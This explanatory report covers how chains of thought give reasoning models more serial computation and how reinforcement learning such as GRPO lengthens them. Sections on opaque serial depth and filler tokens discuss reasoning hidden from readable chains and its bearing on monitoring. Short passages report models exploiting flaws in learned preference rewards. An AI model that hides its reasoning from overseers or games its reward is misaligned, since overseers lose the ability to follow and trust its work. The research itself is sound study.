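# Long chains of thought in reasoning models, and whether training can deepen their serial reasoning

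## What reasoning models are and how they came about

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, after pretraining, to write out a long stretch of intermediate work, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the idea popular in September 2024. In the textbook *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up*, Raschka (2026) writes that almost all current language models either are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) uses "reasoning" as a technical term for working through a task step by step in text, and warns against taking it to mean that the models reason as people do.

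Each written step can use the results of the steps before it, so a chain of thought may let a model carry out longer computations than it could in one go. The rest of this report covers how much this happens in practice and whether more training increases it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. These are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. To produce one token, the network processes all the text so far, from its first layer to its last, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward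 pass. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, so a hard problem gets no more layers per token than an easy one.

Developers make these models in two phases. In the first phase, pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not been trained to answer questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

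Post-training covers everything developers do to the base model afterwards, and it has two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can work without good answers to copy, as long as there is a reliable way to recognise them.

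### One problem, with and without steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with the problem of how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when prompted to answer at once. When prompted to show its work, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

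In the direct answer, the model has to do both the subtraction and the addition within the layers of a single forward pass. In the worked answer, one forward pass writes a "3" into the text. That token carries the result from the last layer of the network back to the first, so a later pass only has to add 6 to it.

The worked answer also uses more forward passes, so the gain might have come from the extra computation alone. Wei and colleagues tested this by prompting models to write a row of dots before the answer, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters. Accuracy was about the same as without any steps. It was also about the same when the model gave its answer first and the reasoning afterwards. For these models, at least, both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. The test is weaker evidence about what a model could learn to do with dots,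 since Wei and colleagues did not train their models.

### From prompting to training

Researchers had trained models on written reasoning before 2022, but paying people to write it was expensive. Wei and colleagues avoided this cost by putting eight hand-written worked examples before each question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT model and of Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters. On one-step problems, it helped little or lowered accuracy. Models with fewer than roughly 100 billion parameters wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense, and scored worse than they did without them.

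Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that ended in a right answer and found 48 of them sound throughout. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 23 were almost correct, with only a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. Later in 2022, other researchers found that telling a model to think step by step could produce a chain without any examples. The programmer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggests seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick.

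Prompting draws on whatever ability a model already has. The next move was to train on the chains themselves, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did so with chains that the model had written. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The model attempts a large set of questions, writing its reasoning each time. A few worked examples in the prompt show it the form.
2. The researchers keep the chains that led to the correct answer and discard the rest.
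3. Where the model failed, they show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. They keep the successful results, with the hint removed.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and start again with the improved model.

The loop raised GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The same model fine-tuned to answer directly scored 12.5 percentage points lower, and a fine-tuned model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, GPT-J's accuracy rose from near zero to 89.5% after 16 rounds.

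STaR kept every chain whose final answer was right without checking the reasoning, so chains that got there by luck also went into the training set. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this amounts to a rough form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main baseline, and objects that training for accuracy alone often damages calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

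### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Two and a half years passed between STaR and the first commercial reasoning model. Lambert offers some reasons in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on post-training. Reinforcement learning on language models became more stable, and several sources suggest that base models were not good enough for it until about 2024. Developers also turned to mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. It can compare a model's answer for the sum of all primes below 20 with 77, or run a function the model wrote against tests. Training a model with these checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier reinforcement learning on chatbots had mostly relied on learned estimates of what people would prefer, which a model can learn to exploit.

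OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute, the computation spent when someone uses the finished model. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw chain, citing its wish to monitor chains that had not been trained to look acceptable, as well as competitive advantage. It published little about the training, so commentaries such as *o1 a technical primer* had to reconstruct the method from a few sentences in the announcement.

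In January 2025, Guo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe for training a reasoning model. They first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no example solutions to copy. They rewarded the model for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the proper places. The reward did not favor length or any style of reasoning, yet the responses grew longer during training and came to include checking, backtracking and second attempts. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the released model, R1, the team began with a few thousand readable examples and alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning.

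DeepSeek also released several smaller models that it made by distillation, which means training one model on chains of thought that another has written. The smaller model learns by imitation and doesn't need reinforcement learning of its own. According to Guo and colleagues, the distilled models reasoned better than the ordinary chat versions of the same small models. Open copies of the whole approach followed within weeks. One was Open-Reasoner-Zero, which Lambert dates to February 2025 and which came with its training code and data.

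### Effort settings

The early reasoning models were separate products. During 2025, developers began to build reasoning into their general models and let users choose how much of it to use. Qwen 3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, let users switch between thinking and answering directly. Some other models let users set a token budget for reasoning.

As of late 2026, users usually control how much a model reasons by choosing a named level of effort. *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, lists the levels for each maker. OpenAI's run from "none" to "max", though no single model accepts all of them. DeepSeek has three levels, and users can only turn reasoning on or off in Mistral's models. Anthropic and Google have deprecated token budgets in favour of effort levels. Users can no longer turn reasoning off on several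 leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

The effort setting is only a loose guide to the length of the chain. In GPT-5.6 the setting is a ceiling, so the model may produce no reasoning tokens (the tokens that make up the chain) on an easy question, even at a high setting. OpenAI's developer guide, which in November 2026 recommended GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, gives the usual range as a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI does not show these tokens to users of its API, but charges for them as output.

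### Serial and parallel computation

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Making a loaf of bread is serial in this sense, because a baker must mix the dough before it can rise and let it rise before baking it. A hundred bakers with a hundred ovens can work in parallel and make a hundred loaves in the time one baker takes to make one, but they cannot finish the first loaf any sooner.

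Inference compute can go into serial or parallel work. A longer chain of thought gives a model room for more serial steps. Sampling many answers to the same question is parallel, since no attempt can read the others. OpenAI did both with o1, which scored 74% on the AIME with one chain per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The extra 19 points came from parallel sampling and selection, not from deeper chains.

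Products sometimes control both with one setting. On xAI's grok-4.20-multi-agent, the top effort setting determines how many agents work together. GPT-5.6 has an "Ultra" setting that, according to Raschka, uses about as much effort as "max" but works faster by using four subagents.

Length and serial depth can differ even within a single chain. In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, a model working in writing may test 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on in order, although no test needs the result of another. It then adds the eight primes with a running total, which takes seven additions, each using the result of the one before. Adding the primes in pairs, and then adding the resulting sums in pairs, would take only three rounds. The problem is shallow, and the chain is long mostly because the model can write only one token at a time.

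### Longer, better, or further

Claims that training has improved a model's reasoning can mean three different things, and each calls for its own evidence.

The chains get longer, which anyone with access to the reasoning tokens can check by counting them. But length has no value in itself, and Guo and colleagues concede that R1 still overthinks simple questions.

Training may also make the chains better at a given length. To test this, researchers would compare a model before and after further training, with the number of reasoning tokens held fixed. Otherwise, a higher score may only show that the model now writes more. OpenAI's published charts for o1 plot accuracy against training compute and, separately, against the compute used to answer, but do not make this comparison.

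The remaining claim is that trained models solve problems that the base model could not solve at all. One attempt per problem is a poor test of this, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but do so only rarely. Researchers therefore often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts and the trained model solves it half the time, training has made a rare success common, which is valuable but different from enabling the model to solve a problem it never could before. DeepSeek leans towards the more modest reading, in which pretraining on mathematics and code lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picks out and strengthens the good ones. Lambert lists the question as open. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues had already found that their training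 loop, without hints, stopped improving once the model could solve no new problems in its training set. Training with an outcome reward alone faces the same obstacle, because when every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same score and there is no better one to reinforce.

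## Why writing out steps gives a model more serial computation

Nearly all reasoning models are transformers, networks whose layers each perform two steps at every position in the text. The first step, attention, gathers information from that position and earlier ones, and the second processes that information. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a result in a 48-layer network can depend on at most 48 of these two-step rounds in a row. A longer text adds positions for the network to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

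Writing a token gets around this limit because the next forward pass can start from a result that took all 48 layers to compute and apply 48 more, as in the cafeteria problem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero. With 1,000 written tokens, up to 1,000 forward passes can build on one another.

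Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Later passes can also use the internal numbers from earlier passes, but each layer can use only those from the layers below it. In a standard transformer, a result from the top of the network can therefore return to the bottom only through the written text.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone shuffles them four times. Each shuffle is a list of five numbers that gives the previous position of the cup now in each place. The first shuffle, 2 3 1 5 4, moves the cup in position 2 to position 1, the cup in position 3 to position 2, and so on.

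| Shuffle | Where the cups come from | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 2 | 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |
| 3 | 3 2 5 1 4 | C B E D A |
| 4 | 1 4 3 2 5 | C D E B A |

Someone who writes down the arrangement after each shuffle needs only the latest arrangement and the next shuffle to work out the next arrangement, so the thousandth step is as easy as the first. A model can do the same in its chain of thought, which gets longer as the number of shuffles increases.

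A model that answers immediately has to do all the shuffles within its layers. If it followed the cups through one shuffle per layer, it could handle only as many shuffles as it has layers. A faster method is to combine the shuffles in pairs. The first two shuffles are equivalent to the single shuffle 4 2 3 1 5, and the last two are equivalent to 3 1 5 2 4. Neither calculation depends on the other, so the model can do both at the same time. Combining the two results gives 3 4 5 2 1, which turns A B C D E into C D E B A, as before.

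This method needs two rounds for four shuffles, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of shuffles, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

### AC0, TC0 and P

Theorists study what a fixed number of layers can do by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth determines how long the circuit would take if each gate worked as soon as its inputs were ready. Theorists ask how size and depth must grow as the input gets longer.

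AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that length. These circuits are weak at counting. For example, they can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s.

TC0 has the same limits on depth and size but also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible, so TC0 includes the problem of deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s.

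P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input. P puts no limit on depth. It includes solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a network of one-way streets connects one place to another. Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0. Nearly all of them believe that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

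Tracking the five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC1, a class between TC0 and P whose circuits can deepen in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If circuits of fixed depth could track the cups, they could solve every problem in NC1, which most theorists doubt. Five is the smallest number of cups for which tracking is this hard.

### What longer chains make possible

Two groups have worked out how the range of problems a model can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. Li and colleagues compared chains of thought with circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared them with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer. Both groups kept the number of layers fixed as the input length, n, grew.

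| Written steps | Li and colleagues | Merrill and Sabharwal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in AC0, or in TC0 if the network uses more precise numbers | Only problems in TC0 (from their earlier work) |
| In proportion to log n | The same limits as with no steps | Only problems in L, which are solvable with memory that grows like log n |
| In proportion to n | Every regular language | Every regular language, but nothing that needs memory growing faster than n |
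| Polynomial in n | Every problem in P | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once from start to finish. The cup problem is an example, because the machine only has to remember which of 120 possible arrangements the five cups are in.

The proofs of what chains can do show how to build a suitable network. Li and colleagues start from any circuit and order its gates so that each comes after its inputs. The network then writes one gate's output per token. At each step, attention looks up the values of the gate's inputs, and the rest of the layer computes the gate's output. A chain of T tokens can therefore reproduce any circuit with T gates, no matter how deep it is.

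Merrill and Sabharwal use one token per step of the Turing machine. Each token records what the machine has just changed, and later passes reconstruct the machine's current memory from these records. With a number of tokens proportional to n², a transformer could solve the one-way streets problem by an ordinary search.

Very short chains add little because a circuit could try every possible chain in parallel. If each token can only be 0 or 1, ten tokens have only 1,024 possible sequences. A circuit could try all of them at once in separate copies, check which sequence the model would really write, and take the answer from that copy. This makes the circuit much wider but hardly any deeper. When the chain grows like log n, the number of copies grows only polynomially, so the circuit stays within its size limit. With 100 tokens, it would need about 10³⁰ copies. Li and colleagues use this argument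 to get a tighter limit for short chains than Merrill and Sabharwal do, though under different assumptions about arithmetic.

The AC0 limit assumes that the network stores each number with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. For TC0, Li and colleagues let the precision grow with log n, but their proof covers only fixed-point numbers, while real models use floating-point numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal also let the precision grow with log n. Their constructions also change the standard transformer so that attention spreads its weight equally over a chosen set of positions, no position attends to itself, and each layer can rescale a selected part of its input. Their upper limits hold with or without these changes. The claim that chains whose length grows in proportion to n add power depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1.

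### What training finds

These results describe what happens as the input grows without limit, so none of them gives a number of shuffles at which a real model must fail. If one layer could carry out one round of pairing, a network with 20 layers could handle a million shuffles without writing out any steps.

The results also concern expressive power, which means whether any setting of the parameters would solve the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their upper limits apply to learning too, because no training method will help if no setting can solve the problem. But a proof that a suitable setting exists does not show that training can find it. They suggest studying how fine-tuning methods such as reinforcement learning might help models use the power of a chain of thought.

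The recipe from Li and colleagues shows how large this gap can be. It stores the circuit's wiring in the numbers that mark each position in the text, and it allows a different network for every input length. Li and colleagues argue that developers do tend to build larger models for longer inputs. They also concede that a model with separately learned numbers for each position cannot learn anything about positions missing from its training data.

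Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on the five-item shuffles and three other tasks. Without a chain, accuracy on the shuffles was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five numbers. Even networks with few layers did well when the chain listed each arrangement in turn. Combining the shuffles in pairs would have needed only a few layers at moderate lengths, so the failures without a chain probably reflect what training found more than what the networks could express.

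A written chain also gives the model more to learn from, since every step comes with a correct answer. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training other networks to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as text. These networks did better than those trained on the final answer alone. Feeding the results back in improved performance further on the shuffles, repeated squaring and working out a circuit's output, by a wide margin when the network had few layers.

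In all these experiments, the researchers decided which intermediate results the model should write. A model trained with an outcome reward has to find useful steps itself, and the theorems do not show whether it will.

### Problems that parallel work cannot shorten

Li and colleagues call the five-cup problem inherently serial because a fixed depth is probably not enough to solve it. Yet a hundred people could track the cups much faster than one person by combining shuffles in pairs. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a problem is inherently serial only if it is outside the class TC. TC contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of the input length. The five-cup problem is in TC, so it is parallel by this definition.

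A better candidate for an inherently serial problem is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit on a given input. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates one by one, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every circuit. The problem is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give a fast parallel method for every problem in P. Liu and colleagues assume that no such method exists, and they acknowledge that their distinction would no longer hold if TC equaled P.

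The hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough. Liu and colleagues apply it to cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

The case is strongest for cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once according to simple rules. In the automaton Rule 110, each cell updates based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Eight rules cover every combination of these states. Those rules are enough to imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting Rule 110 would be a shortcut for every computation.

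For mathematics, Liu and colleagues argue by analogy, comparing the arithmetic operations in a grade-school word problem, which depend on one another, to the gates of a circuit. But real word problems have only a few operations, so a claim about endlessly growing circuits has little bearing on them. Liu and colleagues accept that their claims are about the general case. Many problems in practice may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

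They also cite experiments on mathematics benchmarks in which one longer chain beat a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. This fits the hypothesis but is a weak test of parallel work in general, because the attempts in a vote, unlike the people pairing shuffles, cannot divide up the problem or use each other's partial results.

Running a network many times does not always add serial depth. Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, start from noise and refine it over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model's network is limited to TC0 and the output has a fixed size, the whole process is also limited to TC0, even with infinitely many steps. The proof assumes the model is well trained. Written chains of thought have no such limit, because later steps can use results from earlier ones.

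### Opaque serial depth

A chain of thought splits a long computation into stretches separated by readable text. The amount of serial work that fits into one stretch matters to anyone who wants to follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring this by opaque serial depth, which they define in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through interpretable intermediate steps.

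Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this by counting elementary operations. Counting layers would be rougher, since designers disagree on what counts as a layer and some layers do more than others. The researchers treat the whole computation, including every forward pass, as one large circuit in which each gate can combine two numbers, for instance by adding them, or apply a simple function to one. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. Someone then has to mark which points in the circuit are interpretable. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens.

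Opaque serial depth is the longest path between interpretable points, measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same results as the model. The size limit rules out a table of the correct output for every possible input, which could be shallow but impossibly large. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that gives the same results provides an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models from their published designs.

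| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has little effect on the bound. For the 27B model, each doubling of the length adds 20, and at the maximum length these additions account for only 340 of the bound's total of 11,662.

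A model with more parameters is not necessarily deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates depth bounds automatically. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they worked out by hand. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, which uses only 11 billion of them for each token. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

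These bounds are upper limits on a model's hidden serial computation, and a model may do far less. 11,662 elementary operations also amount to far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning, since a single layer takes a great many operations.

The measure also depends on whether the tokens are interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to judgement. They suggest testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and looking at how training shaped the text. Pretraining on human writing pushes a model towards using words as people do, while training for correct answers rewards any text that helps produce them. If the chain became unreadable, it would no longer break up the computation, and the opaque serial depth would grow roughly in proportion to the chain's length. Passing internal numbers instead of tokens from one step to the next would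 have a similar effect.

### What models can do without a chain

The most direct way to measure what a model can do without a chain of thought is to stop it from writing one. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, report doing this with 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They tested the models on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other areas, using prompts and output restrictions to prevent reasoning before the answer. For each question, they estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

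GPT-5.5's time horizon without a chain of thought was about 3 minutes. Across the series, this horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If the central trend continues, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, but the wide interval makes these figures very uncertain. The evaluation group METR found in earlier work that horizons on software tasks doubled about twice as fast with a chain of thought. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

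Some of the human times came from records or small trials, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimated the rest. The trend was roughly the same on just the questions with measured times. Some questions test factual recall, which can raise a model's score without any reasoning. On the other hand, reasoning models have little practice at answering without a chain of thought, which may lower their scores, so better prompting might help.

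We also can't convert three minutes of human work into a number of serial steps. A person may do several things in sequence that a model can do in parallel, and may spend time recalling a fact that the model retrieves immediately.

Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini, an earlier reasoning model, used to answer it. They ran o3-mini eight times on each question and took the length of its shortest successful chain. By this measure, GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought had a horizon of about 1,500 tokens, meaning it could often answer questions for which o3-mini had written chains of about that length.

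### Filler tokens

Meaningless filler before a model's answer, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100, adds forward passes that the model can use for parallel computation, but it does not increase serial depth. Wei and colleagues found that rows of dots did not help the 2022 models. Li and colleagues' theory could explain this, because a dot carries no result back to the first layer.

Some recent models do benefit from filler tokens. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested filler on several commercial models that had no special training for it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that in his tests, 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require combining three facts.

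Brauer and colleagues found similar effects in two models with published parameters. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36% on chains of simple equations in which each value depends on an earlier one. DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points on adding two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of two elements. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help.

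Brauer and colleagues translated the internal numbers at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 answered the equation problems immediately, earlier values in the chain appeared in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With filler, the values appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler computation therefore looked more like a single forward pass spread over more positions than a series of written steps.

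The model also used what it stored there. Brauer and colleagues replaced the internal numbers at the filler positions with those from a similar problem that had a different intermediate value. The model changed its answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases it gave the answer to the other problem. Most of the changed answers matched neither problem, so the filler positions mattered but did not hold everything the model needed.

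Gains from filler don't always come from extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code. Filler improved many of them, by up to 13 percentage points, but the results varied with the model, the task and the choice of filler. In Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting variables and none helped with nested arithmetic. On one version of the multiplication task, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. The model could not have worked on the question at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

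Baherwani and colleagues also tried to strengthen the effect by training Qwen3-235B. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly prefer certain kinds of filler, but neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit that persisted when they tested the model afterwards.

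## How reinforcement learning makes chains of thought longer

R1-Zero's chains of thought kept growing during training, even though DeepSeek did not reward the model for writing more. Several things could have caused this, and not all of them involve better reasoning. Some come from details of the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024.

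### One training step of GRPO

Suppose a model attempts the same question eight times, and a program finds two of the answers correct. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, a number that shows how well the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

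Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the correct answers more probable and every token in the wrong answers less probable, with larger adjustments for advantages further from zero. If all eight answers start with the same word, the adjustments to that word cancel, because the two correct answers raise its probability with a weight of 1.73 each and the six wrong answers lower it with a weight of 0.58 each. The remaining changes are mostly where correct and wrong answers differ. Since all the tokens in an answer share one advantage, training also reinforces any mistaken step in an answer that came out right. When all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

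GRPO also limits how far the model can change. To save time, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at once, split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the model after each batch. By the second batch, the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO tracks this with a ratio, ρ, which is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each question, training tries to maximise

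average over the group of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

where A is the advantage. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the model gains nothing from making a correct answer more than 1.2 times as probable as it was, or a wrong answer less than 0.8 times as probable. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team set ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, which is a very loose limit. A lower value stopped the model from learning from many tokens, and a higher one risked making training unstable.

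KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its starting point.

GRPO is a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs less compute. PPO normally trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is difficult with long chains because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. PPO also usually applies its KL penalty at every token, which DeepSeek's researchers think may discourage long answers. When they tested a smaller model on mathematics problems, PPO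 with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning.

### How R1-Zero grew

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final figure to 86.7%. The average response grew steadily longer over the same period, and at one point the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when going back over its work.

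For the first 8,200 steps, DeepSeek limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. An answer that the limit cuts off earns no reward for correctness, so the old limit had probably been keeping the chains shorter. The jump suggests that some of the extra length helped the model solve problems, but it can't show how much, because DeepSeek was still training the model.

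### From R1-Zero to R1

To make the released model readable and more generally useful, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. The team sampled answers from R1-Zero to thousands of questions and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the chains in a conversational style, another model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The team fine-tuned a model on these examples.
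2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping the chain in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance.
3. It sampled new answers from the resulting model, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them, along with 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens and the programming ones about 7,400.
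4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests. Learned estimates of human preferences contributed to the reward only in the last 400 steps, because with more steps the model began to exploit their flaws.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
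| R1-Dev1 | Stage 1 | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| R1-Dev2 | Stage 2 | 74.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | Stage 3 | 78.1% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| R1 | Stage 4 | 79.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

The extra stages improved programming and instruction following far more than mathematics. On problems from the Chinese national high-school olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%.

R1-Zero scored 15.6% on the AIME at the start of its reinforcement learning, so the stage 1 fine-tuning on a few thousand polished chains achieved about 70% of R1-Zero's improvement. Reinforcement learning had to find those chains, but another model could learn much of their content by imitating them.

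### When longer chains earn more reward

An outcome reward can indirectly favour longer chains. Suppose the model wrote "wait" and found an error in only two of the group of eight answers, and those two were the correct ones. Training then makes "wait" more likely at similar points, so later chains contain more checking. It also makes the model less likely to stop where the wrong answers stopped.

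Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning improves a model more if the model has first been trained on long chains. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, on correct solutions from other models. One version learned from the long chains of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and the other from the short solutions of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the long-chain version passed 70% and was still improving when the experiment ended, while the short-chain version levelled off below 55%. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores of models trained on long chains by more than three percentage points, and barely raised the scores of those trained on short ones.

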